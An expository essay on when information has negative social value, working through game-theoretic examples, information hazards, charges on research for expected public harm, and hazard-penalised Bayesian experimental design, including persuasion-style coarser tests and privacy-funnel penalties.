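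This sounds worse than it is, because the result also applies to someone deciding alone. In one of the paper's examples, a person chooses between a safe option and a risky one after seeing a noisy signal about which is better. A new signal with far fewer harmless errors but a few more harmful ones can carry more bits and still be worth less to her. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, because the new signal swaps one kind of error for another instead of only removing noise from the old one. A sensitive test and a strict test of the technique differ in the same way. If signals can be changed only by adding or removing noise, more information never has negative value for a single person who chooses well.

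The theorem is therefore stronger evidence that bits are a bad measure of value than that information often hurts. It also concerns small changes, and Bertschinger and colleagues point out that people may still prefer full information to none. Particular cases like the shortcut, where removing all the noise makes everyone late, are better evidence that information can hurt a society.

### Learning in secret

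Bertschinger and colleagues also discuss two competing firms, a leader and a follower, using payoffs from earlier work by Bagwell. The leader can flood the market or hold its output steady, and the follower can cut back or hold steady. Each cell gives the leader's profit and then the follower's.

| | Follower cuts back | Follower holds steady |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader floods the market** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
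| **Leader holds steady** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the leader holds steady, since that earns it more whatever the follower does. The follower then holds steady too, and each earns 4. If the follower instead sees the leader's choice before making its own, and the leader knows this, the leader floods the market because the follower's best response is to cut back. The leader then earns 5, and the follower's profit falls from 4 to 2, even though the only change is that the follower knows more.

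The follower would like to promise to ignore what it sees and hold steady, but the leader knows that once the market is flooded, keeping that promise would earn the follower 1 instead of 2. The follower can still ignore the evidence, as Good's proof requires, but doing so no longer yields the old payoff because the leader has already flooded the market. Gossner's *Ability and knowledge* (2010) formalizes this idea by proving that knowing more in a game is equivalent to having a larger set of strategies. A larger set never hurts someone acting alone, but a rival can take advantage of it.

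If the follower had looked without the leader suspecting it, the leader would not have changed moves and the follower would still have earned 4. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues that information should be valued this way, with the other players' information unchanged. The usual examples compare two games, one in which everybody knows that the player is informed and one in which everybody knows that she isn't. Neyman puts both situations inside one larger game and improves only one player's information. That player then can't be worse off in equilibrium.

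This helps explain why *Freemium Model for Information Provision* (2026) calls it well known that even private information sometimes has negative value in a game. Other players may know that someone has the information without knowing its content. Information can also hurt a person who will hear from a better-informed adviser with his own aims. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) shows that, in some games, she can do worse by investigating beforehand. Good's theorem follows from the fact that a lone decision maker's curve of expected utility against belief always bends upwards. The listener's curve need not bend upwards, presumably because what the adviser chooses to tell her depends on what she already believes.

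### A hostile actor and the technique test

In the technique test, society pays 10 to apply the technique and gains 30 if it works. With a prior of 0.2, a perfect test was worth $+4$. Suppose a hostile actor could also use the technique, for a different purpose. Each attempt costs him 4. If the technique works, he gains 10 and society loses 50. If it doesn't, he gains nothing and society loses nothing. When he believes that the technique works with probability $p$, his expected gain from trying is $10p-4$, so he tries only if $p$ is above 0.4.

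At a prior of 0.2, he would expect to lose 2 by going ahead, so he stays out. If society runs the test and publishes the result, a positive result raises his expected gain to 6 and he goes ahead. A positive result has probability 0.2, so expected harm rises from 0 to $0.2\times50=10$. The test also improves society's own decision, which is worth 4, so its net value is $4-10=-6$.

At a prior of 0.5, he expects to gain 1 by trying, so he would try without any test, and the expected harm is $0.5\times50=25$. If society publishes a test, he tries only after a positive result. His attempt would have succeeded in those cases anyway, so the expected harm is still 25. Society would have applied the technique untested for an expected utility of 5, and with the test it expects $0.5\times20=10$, so the test is worth $+5$.

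| | Prior 0.2 | Prior 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Information gained (bits) | 0.722 | 1 |
| Gain from society's better decision | 4 | 5 |
| Expected harm without the test | 0 | 25 |
| Expected harm with a public test | 10 | 25 |
| Social value of the test | −6 | +5 |

Society should run the test that provides more bits in this case, but more bits don't in themselves make a test safer. Close to the hostile actor's threshold, a public test provides 0.965 bits and has a value of $-13.4$ at a prior of 0.39, while at 0.41 it provides 0.977 bits and has a value of $+5.9$. The amount of information hardly changes, but the value changes sign because the actor is waiting for good news at 0.39 and has already decided to act at 0.41.

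The sign of the experiment's value depends on whose decision the result changes. At a prior of 0.2, a positive result leads both society and the hostile actor to invest in the technique, and his decision does more harm than society's does good. At a prior of 0.5, both would invest without the experiment, so a positive result changes neither decision. All the value comes from a negative result, which saves society the 10 it would have spent on a useless technique. It also saves the hostile actor his 4.

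Other responses by society would change the figures. Suppose it could stop him, at a loss of 10, once it knew that the technique worked. It would do so after a positive result and still gain 10 overall, so a public test at a prior of 0.2 would be worth $0.2\times10=+2$. A coarser test might also persuade society but not him, since society needs a probability of only $1/3$ before it applies the technique.

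At a prior of 0.2, the test keeps its full value of 4 if only society learns the result, but keeping the report secret isn't enough to ensure that. If society visibly starts to use the technique after a positive result, the hostile actor can work out what the test found. If society publishes negative results and withholds positive ones, anyone who knows about the test can infer a positive result from silence. Bostrom (2011) similarly observes in *Information Hazards* that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable.

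Suppose society can keep the result secret but can't hide its use of the technique. Using it after a positive result would bring a gain of 20 and a loss of 50, so society would do better not to use it, whatever the test showed. The test would be worth nothing but do no harm. Leaks, and the chance that somebody else runs the same test, make secrecy an even weaker protection.

### What the hostile actor gains

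Good's theorem also applies to the hostile actor. At a prior of 0.2, the public test gives him a 0.2 chance of gaining 6, so it is worth 1.2 to him. At a prior of 0.5, it raises his expected gain from 1 to 3, so it is worth 2. As long as society doesn't change its behaviour because he is informed, the test can't have negative value for him, since he can ignore the result.

In a zero-sum conflict, society loses whatever its enemy gains, so the enemy's having information can never help society. This holds even if society knows that the enemy is informed and responds as well as it can, by Lehrer and Rosenberg's result for games in which only one side learns more. A companion paper, *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003), extends this to long conflicts. It shows that one source of information is better than another for the informed side, in every such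 game, exactly when it is more informative in Blackwell's sense. So in a purely zero-sum conflict, society loses nothing by blurring information that only its enemy sees.

Few real conflicts are that pure, and the technique test isn't one. A successful attempt brings the hostile actor a net gain of 6 and society a loss of 50, so a test worth only 1.2 to him can raise society's expected loss by 10. The two sides can also share an interest. Suppose that each of his failed attempts brings society a loss of 8, perhaps because of the mess it leaves. At a prior of 0.5, he would try without the test result, but he wouldn't try if he learned that the technique doesn't work. Telling him the result would then spare society the loss of 8 with probability 0.5, which is worth 4 to society and 2 to him. A rule of withholding all information from hostile actors would lose that benefit.

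### What counts as an information hazard

The usual name for the general problem is Bostrom's term "information hazard", which he defines as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". His subtypes include both kinds of loss described here. Insurance that collapses because everybody knows too much is an "unveiling hazard", and information that makes an enemy stronger is an "enemy hazard". He notes that showing that something is possible, as a positive result in the technique test would, can help someone who wants to copy it, even without any details of how it was done.

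The definition of an information hazard is much broader than negative expected value, because it covers any true information that might lead to harm, whatever its benefits. By the same reasoning, information that helps the police catch the hostile actor is a hazard to him. A positive result at a prior of 0.5 could easily qualify, since he will use the technique and harm society, even though the test adds nothing to the expected harm and is worth running. Calling a result an information hazard is a reason to work out its social value, which may still be positive.

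Bostrom catalogues the ways in which knowledge can do harm, but leaves open how common these harms are and how they compare with the benefits. "In many cases, the best response is no response", he writes, because the benefits of information may be so large that society invests too little in it even after counting the hazards. Ignorance also has dangers, which are often greater. He warns that secrecy policies have tended to serve special interests, and that exceptions made for convenience could weaken the norms of seeking and reporting the truth.

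Still, he thinks there are alternatives to openness other than censorship. One of the milder responses he lists is to put less effort into discovering certain kinds of information, which in a laboratory means choosing different experiments. The presumption in favour of knowledge still holds, because most experiments probably have no bearing on a hostile actor's decisions. For example, a study of how bridges corrode is worth whatever it contributes to maintaining them, with no harm to subtract.

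## The case for charging an experiment for its expected harm

In 2012, several research groups made strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. Supporters argued that the experiments would improve surveillance and vaccines. Opponents feared that an accident or deliberate misuse would start the kind of pandemic the researchers hoped to prevent. The US government suspended funding for such work and commissioned the firm Gryphon Scientific to study its risks and benefits. The study quantified the risk of accidents but described the benefits only in words, so nobody could use it to calculate the net benefit.

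In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) propose that risk assessors estimate a project's expected harm to the public in money and add it to the project's cost. Reviewers would then decide, as with any other application, whether the science is worth the price. If two projects each need a million dollars and one also carries three million dollars of expected public harm, reviewers would treat that one as a four-million-dollar project. Farquhar and colleagues think that fixed rules about which techniques are too risky would be less responsive, because more important research justifies more risk.

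They suggest two ways to set the price. A legislature could make laboratories liable for any accident, even without negligence, and require them to buy insurance, with the premium as the price. Universities often insure themselves out of their own funds, which wouldn't cover a catastrophe. Alternatively, a public body could commission a risk assessment, convert deaths into money using the standard figures for the value of a statistical life, and collect the charge itself.

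The main argument for a charge is that the people who decide to take a risk currently don't pay for it. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a site at Pirbright in England through badly maintained drains. Prosecutors couldn't show that any party had been negligent, so the government paid for the slaughter of animals, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food. A charge would also divide the work sensibly. Scientists would still judge scientific merit, risk experts would estimate the risk, and the public would decide how much each kind of harm matters, through the courts and legislature or an accountable agency.

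Farquhar and colleagues admit that a charge has several drawbacks. Laboratories would have to pay for accident costs that the public now bears as a hidden subsidy. The researchers suggest raising research budgets to match, so that the charge changes which projects get funded without reducing the total amount of research. Laboratories might conceal accidents if reporting them raised the charge, so assessors may have to ignore recent ones. Insurers may not offer cover, because the market would be small and a pandemic could bankrupt even the largest of them. A cap on liability might bring them in, but it would also weaken the incentive to prevent the worst outcomes. A central assessment doesn't need insurers, but it is more open to political pressure. Some research might also move to countries without a charge.

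Insurance works better for accidents than for dangerous results. If terrorists used information from a published paper, establishing the laboratory's liability would take a long legal dispute. A central body can set its charge in advance, without having to prove later whose paper led to the damage. An earlier version of the proposal, *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016), says that such a charge might therefore also cover information hazards. Gryphon's estimates did not include the risk from information the research would reveal.

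The proposal assumes that risks are easier to estimate than benefits. Nearly the opposite is true for a machine that ranks experiments by expected information gain, because it already has an estimate of the benefit, at least in bits, but none of the harm that would follow if other people learned the result.

### Adding the charge to the score

Designers can supply that number through a harm function $h$, which gives the harm that society should expect from other people's acts when they hold a given posterior. The experiment's score becomes

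$$U(\xi)=\mathrm{EIG}(\xi)-\lambda\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{p(y\mid\xi)}\big[h(p(\theta\mid y,\xi))\big]-h(p(\theta))\Big\}.$$

The expression in braces is the expected harm if people see the result minus the expected harm if nobody runs the experiment. The exchange rate $\lambda$ converts this difference into bits, which gives the hazard penalty.

If $p$ is the probability that the technique works, the hostile actor's threshold of 0.4 and society's loss of 50 in the technique test give

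$$h(p)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if }p\le 0.4,\\ 50p & \text{if }p>0.4.\end{cases}$$

At a prior of 0.2, a perfect public test raises expected harm from 0 to 10, so it scores $0.722-10\lambda$, which is negative if $\lambda$ is above about 0.072.

The formula subtracts the prior harm because the experiment doesn't cause it. At a prior of 0.5, expected harm is 25 with or without a perfect test, so the test should carry no charge. Without the subtraction, it would carry a charge of $25\lambda$, and so would a study of how bridges corrode, because the hostile actor would make his attempt whether or not anyone studied bridges. Every candidate's score would fall by the same amount, so their ranking wouldn't change, but the system might wrongly stop experimenting altogether.

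The subtraction also prevents counting the same harm twice. After a perfect test comes out positive, expected harm is 50. A second perfect test would change nobody's beliefs, so its penalty should be 0, not another 50. With the subtraction, the expected penalties for a series of experiments add up to the expected change in harm from start to finish. Information gains add up in the same way, as Rainforth and colleagues point out, provided the system updates its whole model at each step.

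The new score needs no new theory. Rainforth and colleagues use the term "Bayesian experimental design" for any method that maximises the expected value of a utility calculated from the posterior, and $h$ is calculated from the posterior.

### Computing the charge

A system can estimate the penalty by simulation:

1. Draw a possible truth from the prior, such as "the technique works".
2. Simulate a result that the experiment might give if that were true.
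3. Work out what other people would believe after seeing the result.
4. Find the best response of each person who might do harm, given those beliefs.
5. Record the harm to expect from those responses.
6. Repeat many times, average the harm and subtract the harm expected under the prior.

In a thousand runs of the technique test, about 200 would give a positive result and cause a harm of 50 each. The rest would cause none, so the average harm would be about 10 per run.

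Step 3 concerns the beliefs of the people who read the result, whose priors may differ from the laboratory's. Etzioni and Kadane (1993), in *Optimal Experimental-Design for Anothers Analysis*, consider one party who designs an experiment and another who analyses it, with the same goals but possibly different priors. Their setup leaves out hostile readers, whose goals also differ from the laboratory's.

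Step 4 requires a model of an adversary whom nobody can interview. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) describes a method in which an analyst assigns probabilities to an opponent's aims, abilities and way of reasoning, then uses them to derive a probability for each action he might take. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) gives a simple version, in which the adversary acts if acting has a higher expected utility for him than doing nothing. The analyst is unsure of both utilities, so she gives each a range of values and calculates the probability that acting has the higher expected utility.

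Suppose society doesn't know what an attempt costs the hostile actor, but thinks every figure from 3 to 5 is equally likely. His threshold is then somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5. If he believes the technique works with probability 0.4, he has an even chance of acting, and the expected harm is $0.5\times50\times0.4=10$. If the cost were known to be 4, the expected harm would be 0, because he would gain nothing on average from an attempt.

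Most of the computing goes into step 3, which usually needs a further simulation for every simulated result, as calculating expected information gain does. If the experiment has only a few possible results, like the technique test with its two, the system can go through them one by one, but an instrument with a continuous scale has too many possible results for that.

Estimating harm is also harder than estimating information gain, because $h$ jumps. If a simulation puts a posterior at 0.41 when it should be 0.39, the entropy hardly changes, but the harm goes from 0 to 20.5. Banks have a similar problem when they estimate how likely a portfolio is to have an expected loss above some limit. *MLMC techniques for discontinuous functions* (Giles, 2023) explains how much more computing such a jump requires under multilevel Monte Carlo, a method that combines many rough simulations with a few precise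 ones. Cutting the error to a tenth with this method takes somewhat more than 100 times as much computing for a smooth function and about 316 times as much for a function with a jump. Ordinary nested simulation takes 1,000 times as much, according to the rate in *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (Xu and Wang, 2026).

Under suitable conditions, two newer methods recover most of this loss and need only about as much computing as a smooth function would. Giles and Haji-Ali (2018), in *Multilevel nested simulation for efficient risk estimation*, do most of the computing near the threshold, because an error in the inner simulation matters only there. Xu and Wang first average over one of the random inputs, which smooths out the jump.

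Rare results cause a different problem, because a simulation can easily miss them. Suppose the technique has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, but the hostile actor would do 100,000 units of harm with it after a positive result. The expected harm is still 10. But a simulation of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of producing no positive result, in which case the system charges nothing. If it produces even one, the estimate is at least 100, ten times too high. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the true charge takes about a million runs, compared with 400 for the original technique test. The system can avoid most of these runs by simulating the rare result on purpose and weighting it by its small probability, but only if somebody knows which rare result to look for.

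### Why charging for the probability of danger does nothing

Penalizing an experiment by the probability that the technique works, multiplied by the damage it could do, avoids modelling the hostile actor but has no effect on the choice of experiments. In the technique test, this penalty would be 50 times the posterior.

The reason is that beliefs average back to the prior. Write $p_y$ for the posterior probability that the technique works after result $y$, and take any penalty of the form $h(p)=a+bp$. Then

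$$\mathbb{E}[h(p_y)]=a+b\,\mathbb{E}[p_y]=a+bp=h(p),$$

and the expression in braces is zero for every experiment. Without a test, 50 times the prior is 10. With a perfect test, the average is $0.2\times50+0.8\times0=10$. With the test that is right four times in five, the posterior is 0.5 with probability 0.32 and about 0.06 with probability 0.68, so the average is $0.32\times25+0.68\times2.94\approx10$ again.

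A penalty on the probability of danger could affect the choice of experiments only if some experiment made the danger look more likely whatever its result. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, on the site Read the Sequences, gives an example of such faulty reasoning. In 1631, a priest who heard condemned witches' confessions complained that the courts treated both fear and calm as proof of guilt.

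The result also holds for more than one hypothesis. If designers listed a thousand dangerous hypotheses, gave each a damage figure, and charged experiments for the total of probability times damage, the charge would be zero for every experiment.

They could try to fix this by counting only the increases in probability. At a prior of 0.2, the charge for the perfect test would then be $0.2\times0.8\times50=8$, close to the true figure of 10. But at a prior of 0.5 the charge would be 12.5, even though the test adds no expected harm there and is worth $+5$ to society.

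A useful penalty therefore has to depend on the points at which other people change what they do. The hostile actor stays out while his belief is below 0.4, so a test that only moves it within that range does no harm. He is already committed above 0.4, so a test that keeps his belief in that range doesn't change the expected harm. For example, at a prior of 0.7, a test that leads to 0.5 or 0.9 with equal chance leaves the expected harm at 35. The charge arises when a test moves his belief across the threshold.

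The curve $h$ would be smoother if there were many actors with different thresholds. Suppose many small actors could together do 50 units of harm if the technique works, and their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a belief of $p$, a share $p$ of them would act, so $h(p)=50p^2$. Every informative experiment would then have some charge, because each increase in belief would lead a few more people to act. The perfect test at a prior of 0.2 would raise expected harm from 2 to 10.

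### A coarser test can be better

A coarser test could raise the probability above society's threshold of $1/3$ without taking it past the hostile actor's threshold of 0.4.

Suppose a test passes every technique that works and also three-eighths of those that don't. If the prior probability that a technique works is 0.2, it passes with probability $0.2+0.8\times0.375=0.5$. A pass raises the probability that it works to $0.2/0.5=0.4$, and a fail lowers it to 0. After a pass, the hostile actor's expected gain from an attempt is exactly zero, and we assume he stays out. Society applies the technique for an expected gain of $0.4\times30-10=2$. Since half of all techniques pass, the test is worth $+1$.

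| Prior 0.2 | No test | Coarser test | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gained (bits) | 0 | 0.236 | 0.722 |
| Gain from society's better decision | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Rise in expected harm | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Social value | 0 | +1 | −6 |
| Score with the hazard penalty | 0 | 0.236 | 0.722 − 10λ |

The coarser test scores higher than the perfect one if $\lambda$ is above about 0.049 bits per unit of harm. A lone decision maker would never have a reason to choose the coarser test, because it is a garbled version of the perfect one.

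Economists have studied such designs in the theory of persuasion. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both initially think the probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report whatever he finds. A perfect investigation would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. An investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones leads to a conviction 60% of the time. The judge knows the prosecutor's aim and how he designed the investigation, but convicts after an incriminating report because it raises the probability of guilt to 0.5.

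In the technique test, society is in the prosecutor's position and the hostile actor is in the judge's, except that society wants him not to act and has a decision of its own to make. To find the best test, plot how well off society is if everyone holds the belief $p$:

$$w(p)=\max(0,\,30p-10)-h(p).$$

The curve is flat at 0 up to $p=1/3$ and rises to 2 at 0.4. Just beyond 0.4, the hostile actor enters and the curve drops to about $-18$, then slopes down to $-30$ at $p=1$. A string stretched tightly over the curve would trace its concave envelope, which is the lowest curve that is never below $w$ and never bends upwards. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the envelope's height at the prior is the most that any test can achieve.

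The proof uses a converse of the rule that beliefs average back to the prior. Any set of posteriors that averages to the prior can come from some test. To construct it, as Liang (2022) shows in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, let $\tau(q)$ be the probability that the test should lead to posterior $q$, and give the corresponding result the probability

$$\frac{q(\theta)\,\tau(q)}{p(\theta)}$$

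when the truth is $\theta$. For a posterior of 0.4 half the time, this gives $0.4\times0.5/0.2=1$ if the technique works and $0.6\times0.5/0.8=0.375$ if it doesn't, which are the pass rates of the coarser test.

The string runs straight from 0 at $p=0$ to 2 at $p=0.4$, so its height at the prior of 0.2 is 1. The ends of this segment are the posteriors of the coarser test. The perfect test corresponds to the line from 0 at $p=0$ to $-30$ at $p=1$, whose height at the prior is $-6$. A lone decision maker's curve is always convex, so in that case the string is the same as the perfect test's line.

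The same method works for the score in bits. *Costly Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2013) extends it to investigations whose cost is proportional to the entropy they remove. If that cost is high enough, the prosecutor in the paper no longer chooses an investigation that can prove someone innocent, and an exonerating report leaves the probability of guilt at 0.15. The score with a hazard penalty rewards information instead, which pushes the posteriors as far apart as the harm allows. At a prior of 0.2, the coarser test has the highest score of all possible tests for any $\lambda$ above 0.049, and the perfect test does for any lower value.

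The coarser test may seem too fragile to use because it puts the hostile actor exactly at his threshold. Part of this problem is easy to fix. If he would go ahead when indifferent, society can use a slightly cruder test that leaves him at 0.39 and is still worth 0.87.

His starting beliefs matter more. Suppose he starts with a probability of 0.3 and society with 0.2. Without a test he would stay out, but a pass on the coarser test raises his probability to 0.53 and he goes ahead. Society still thinks the technique works with probability 0.4, so it expects to lose 20 after each pass. The coarser test is then worth $1-10=-9$, which is worse than the perfect test.

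People must also trust that the laboratory knows no more than it has published. Suppose the hostile actor thinks there is a one in ten chance that the laboratory also ran the perfect test in private, and that if it did, it would have announced a negative result. When he hears only of a pass, his probability rises from 0.4 to about 0.43, and he makes his attempt. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but may be able to run others in private and choose which results to disclose. If the receiver is unsure enough about how many others the sender can run, and the sender could gain by disclosing selectively, the sender can't obtain the full benefit of the best public experiment.

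Other results are less discouraging. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) gives conditions under which a sender who discloses selectively does as well as one who has promised to disclose everything, because the receiver allows for what may be missing. Kamenica and Gentzkow also note that some institutions make such promises credible, such as the public registration of clinical trials before enrolment. For a laboratory, running a crude test seems safer than running a precise test and blurring the report, because the precise result could leak.

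### When the charge is a credit

Because $h$ isn't convex everywhere, some experiments lower expected harm, and the formula adds to their score. At a prior of 0.5, the expected harm without a test is 25. A test that is right 65% of the time, whether or not the technique works, moves the posterior to 0.65 or 0.35 with equal probability. At 0.65, the hostile actor goes ahead and the expected harm is 32.5. At 0.35, he gives up and the expected harm is 0. The average is 16.25, so the formula adds $8.75\lambda$ to the test's score.

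Society would apply the technique after either result, so the test doesn't improve society's decision. All of the test's value comes from the attempts that the hostile actor abandons, 35% of which would have succeeded. A perfect test at the same prior would have no such value, because he would abandon only the attempts that would have failed. He isn't deceived by the weaker test, because he knows how often it is wrong, and giving up is still his best response.

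The 65% test provides only 0.066 bits, compared with 1 bit for the perfect test, so it gets the higher score only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.107. The string shows that society can do better still. At a prior of 0.5, the best design is a strict test that passes a third of the techniques that work and none of the others. A pass raises $p$ to 1 but happens only one time in six, and a fail leaves the hostile actor at $p = 0.4$. Expected harm falls from 25 to 8.3, while society does as well from its own use of the technique as it would without a test. The strict test also provides 0.19 bits, more than the 65% test. The best test is strict here because the hostile actor has already decided to act. If he were waiting for good news, the best test would be lenient.

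### What λ converts, and who should set it

The exchange rate $\lambda$ is the number of bits that society would give up to avoid one unit of expected harm. *Bayesian Adaptive Randomization with Compound Utility Functions* (Giovagnoli and Verdinelli, 2023) reviews earlier designs that use such weights to trade an information criterion against another aim. Bits are awkward to trade because the accuracy score behind Bernardo's justification for them has no fixed relation to money or lives, so $\lambda$ has to define one.

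A single value of $\lambda$ can't be right for every experiment. In the technique test at a prior of 0.2, the perfect test gives society 4 units of benefit for 0.722 bits, or about 5.5 per bit. The coarser test gives about 4.2 per bit, and the perfect test at a prior of 0.5 gives 5, so a $\lambda$ of about 0.2 would suit all three reasonably well. But a bit about how bridges corrode might be worth 1,000 units, in which case $\lambda$ should be 0.001. If the system still used 0.2, it would reject a study that provides half a bit and does 10 units of harm, even though that study has a net value of 490.

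The division of work that Farquhar and colleagues recommend suggests that risk experts should estimate $h$ and a publicly accountable body should choose the rate, $\lambda$. The experts would judge how likely people are to misuse a result and how much damage they would do. How much knowledge society should give up to avoid that damage is a question of values. A laboratory that set its own $\lambda$ would have a reason to choose a low one, because it gets the credit for discoveries while other people bear most of the harm.

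Such a body could start from existing budgets when it sets $\lambda$. Suppose it measures harm in dollars, using the value of a statistical life for deaths, and a funder routinely pays 100,000 dollars for experiments that provide about one bit. The funder evidently thinks a bit in that field is worth at least 100,000 dollars, so $\lambda$ should be no more than 0.00001 bits per dollar. An experiment with an expected harm of a million dollars would then lose up to 10 bits, while a test of a single yes-or-no question can provide at most one.

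If designers can say what the information is for, they don't need $\lambda$ at all. They can replace the expected information gain with the value of information and measure the harm on the same scale:

$$U(\xi)=\mathrm{VoI}(\xi)-\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{p(y\mid\xi)}\big[h(p(\theta\mid y,\xi))\big]-h(p(\theta))\Big\}.$$

When other people's acts affect society only through the harm in $h$, this is the social value of information. It is $4-10=-6$ for the perfect test at a prior of 0.2 and $1-0=+1$ for the coarser test, and calculating it doesn't require choosing an exchange rate.

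Scoring an experiment in utility requires someone to estimate its benefit in utility, which Farquhar and colleagues think nobody can do for most research. They point out that even experienced researchers find it hard to say in advance what a new project will be worth. So a score in utility suits an experiment that will inform a known decision, such as whether to apply a particular technique. In basic research, where nobody knows yet what the decisions will be, designers may have to keep measuring information in bits and accept a rough $\lambda$ for each field.

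## Charging for what a result reveals about a dangerous question

The hazard penalty needs a harm function $h$, and so it rests on guesses about a hostile actor's payoffs and beliefs. Designers who don't trust such guesses can charge for the information itself. They name a dangerous question $S$ alongside the useful question $\theta$, and the system picks the experiment that maximises

$$I(\theta;y)-\beta\,I(S;y).$$

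Here $I(\theta;y)$ is the mutual information between the useful question $\theta$ and the result $y$, and $I(S;y)$ is the mutual information between the dangerous question $S$ and $y$. The weight $\beta$ is the number of bits about $\theta$ that the designers would give up to avoid revealing one bit about $S$. Alternatively, they can set a cap $\varepsilon$, and the system then maximises $I(\theta;y)$ among experiments with $I(S;y)\le\varepsilon$. Neither method requires anyone to specify who might misuse the answer, or how.

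### The privacy funnel

The idea comes from research on personal data. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, consider someone who wants to share data $X$ with a company, although $X$ is correlated with a private fact $S$. She releases an altered version $Y$ instead. The privacy funnel is the problem of finding the alteration that reveals least about $S$ while still disclosing at least $R$ bits about $X$:

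$$\min_{p(Y\mid X):\;I(X;Y)\ge R} I(S;Y).$$

If the person penalises the leak instead of setting a minimum disclosure, they maximise $I(X;Y)-\beta I(S;Y)$, which has the same form as the objective for experiments. Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues (2015), in *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints*, study the version that maximises $I(X;Y)$ with a cap on $I(S;Y)$.

Makhdoumi and colleagues try the method on US census records, releasing age, gender and education while hiding age and income. Their algorithm starts with the full data and repeatedly merges the pair of values whose merger removes the most information about $S$. It stops when any further merger would take the disclosure below $R$.

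They show that an adversary with the logarithmic payoff of Bernardo's forecaster gains exactly $I(S;Y)$ on average from seeing $Y$. For other adversaries they prove a bound. Let $C(s,q)$ be the cost to an adversary who settles on beliefs $q$ when the truth is $s$, and let $L$ be the largest absolute value that this cost can take. Seeing $Y$ lowers his expected cost by an amount $\Delta C$, and

$$\Delta C\;\le\;2\sqrt2\,L\sqrt{I(S;Y)},$$

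with the information in nats (a bit is about 0.693 nats). The proof uses only the joint probabilities of $S$ and $Y$, so the bound holds equally well if $Y$ is the result of an experiment. It covers every adversary whose stakes are no larger than $L$, whatever he wants.

The bound guarantees very little in the technique test. The perfect test at a prior of 0.2 reveals 0.722 bits, or 0.50 nats, which gives a bound of about $2L$, but a cost that lies between $-L$ and $L$ can't fall by more than $2L$ in any case. The hostile actor's payoffs run from $-4$ to $6$, so $L$ is 5 if we measure his costs from the midpoint. The bound then allows him a gain of 10, although the test is worth only 1.2 to him. The bound is useful for smaller leaks, but it scales with the square root of the leak, so cutting the leak to a hundredth only cuts the bound to a tenth.

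The bound also limits only the adversary's gain, and society's loss can be far larger. Suppose the prior is 0.39, just below the adversary's threshold of 0.4, and a weak test moves it to 0.37 or 0.41 with equal probability. The test reveals about 0.0012 bits, so the bound limits his expected gain to 0.41. His actual expected gain is only 0.05, but he now makes his attempt half the time, which raises society's expected harm from 0 to 10.25. In a purely zero-sum conflict, society would lose only what he gained, so a tight cap on the leak would protect it.

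### Filtering a result and choosing one

The privacy funnel filters data that somebody already holds, whereas a system that designs experiments chooses which data to produce. Filtering is more flexible, because someone who holds $X$ can blur it however she likes, while an experimenter can only choose among the designs her instruments allow and can't control how likely each result is under a given design.

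If the laboratory decides against the technique test beforehand, it has no result for anyone to leak. Outsiders may learn that it considers the question dangerous, but not the answer. If it instead ran the test and suppressed only positive results, outsiders could infer a positive result from its silence. *Privacy Leakage over Dependent Attributes in One-Sided Differential Privacy* (2021) describes a similar "exclusion attack" on databases that withhold only their sensitive records, in which anyone who finds a record missing can infer that it is sensitive.

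*Active Privacy-Utility Trade-off Against Inference in Time-Series Data Sharing* (Erdemir, Dragotti and Gündüz, 2022) goes part of the way from filtering data to choosing experiments. In its main example, someone wearing a smartwatch chooses which of four sensors to share at each moment. She wants a company to work out quickly whether she is sitting, standing or walking, but not whether she is smoking or drinking. The theory assumes that nobody knows the true answers in advance, as in an experiment.

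*FairBED* (Hedman, Alger and colleagues, 2026) builds this charge into Bayesian experimental design, to collect data that is less likely to produce unfair predictions. In one of its simulations, the experimenter has to find one coordinate of a hidden source without revealing the other. An ordinary sensor responds to the distance from the source, so it can't provide information about one coordinate without also revealing the other. A collimated sensor, which responds mainly along one direction, can measure the useful coordinate while revealing little about the other, but its readings are noisier.

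They also used the method to choose which people's census records to label, with income as the useful question and sex as the sensitive one. When they chose records only for their information about income, a model trained on the data predicted income correctly 83.8% of the time, and another predicted sex correctly 75.8% of the time. With a heavy charge for information about sex, the figures fell to 79.6% and 66.3%. But sex is a sensitive attribute, not a hazard, so these results give little evidence of how well it would work to charge for what a result reveals about a dangerous technique.

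### Two questions and two experiments

Suppose the dangerous question is whether the technique works, with the usual prior of 0.2. The useful question is whether a new coating resists rust, with a prior of 0.5, and the answers are unrelated. A clean test examines only the coating and is right 90% of the time. A joint test answers both questions with certainty and cannot be run to answer only one.

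The clean test scores 0.531 for any $\beta$, because it reveals nothing about the technique. The joint test scores $1-0.722\beta$, so the clean test scores higher if $\beta$ is above about 0.65. A cap below 0.722 bits also rules out the joint test. Either rule avoids the 10 units of expected harm that a public joint test would cause, and neither requires the designers to know the hostile actor's costs or threshold.

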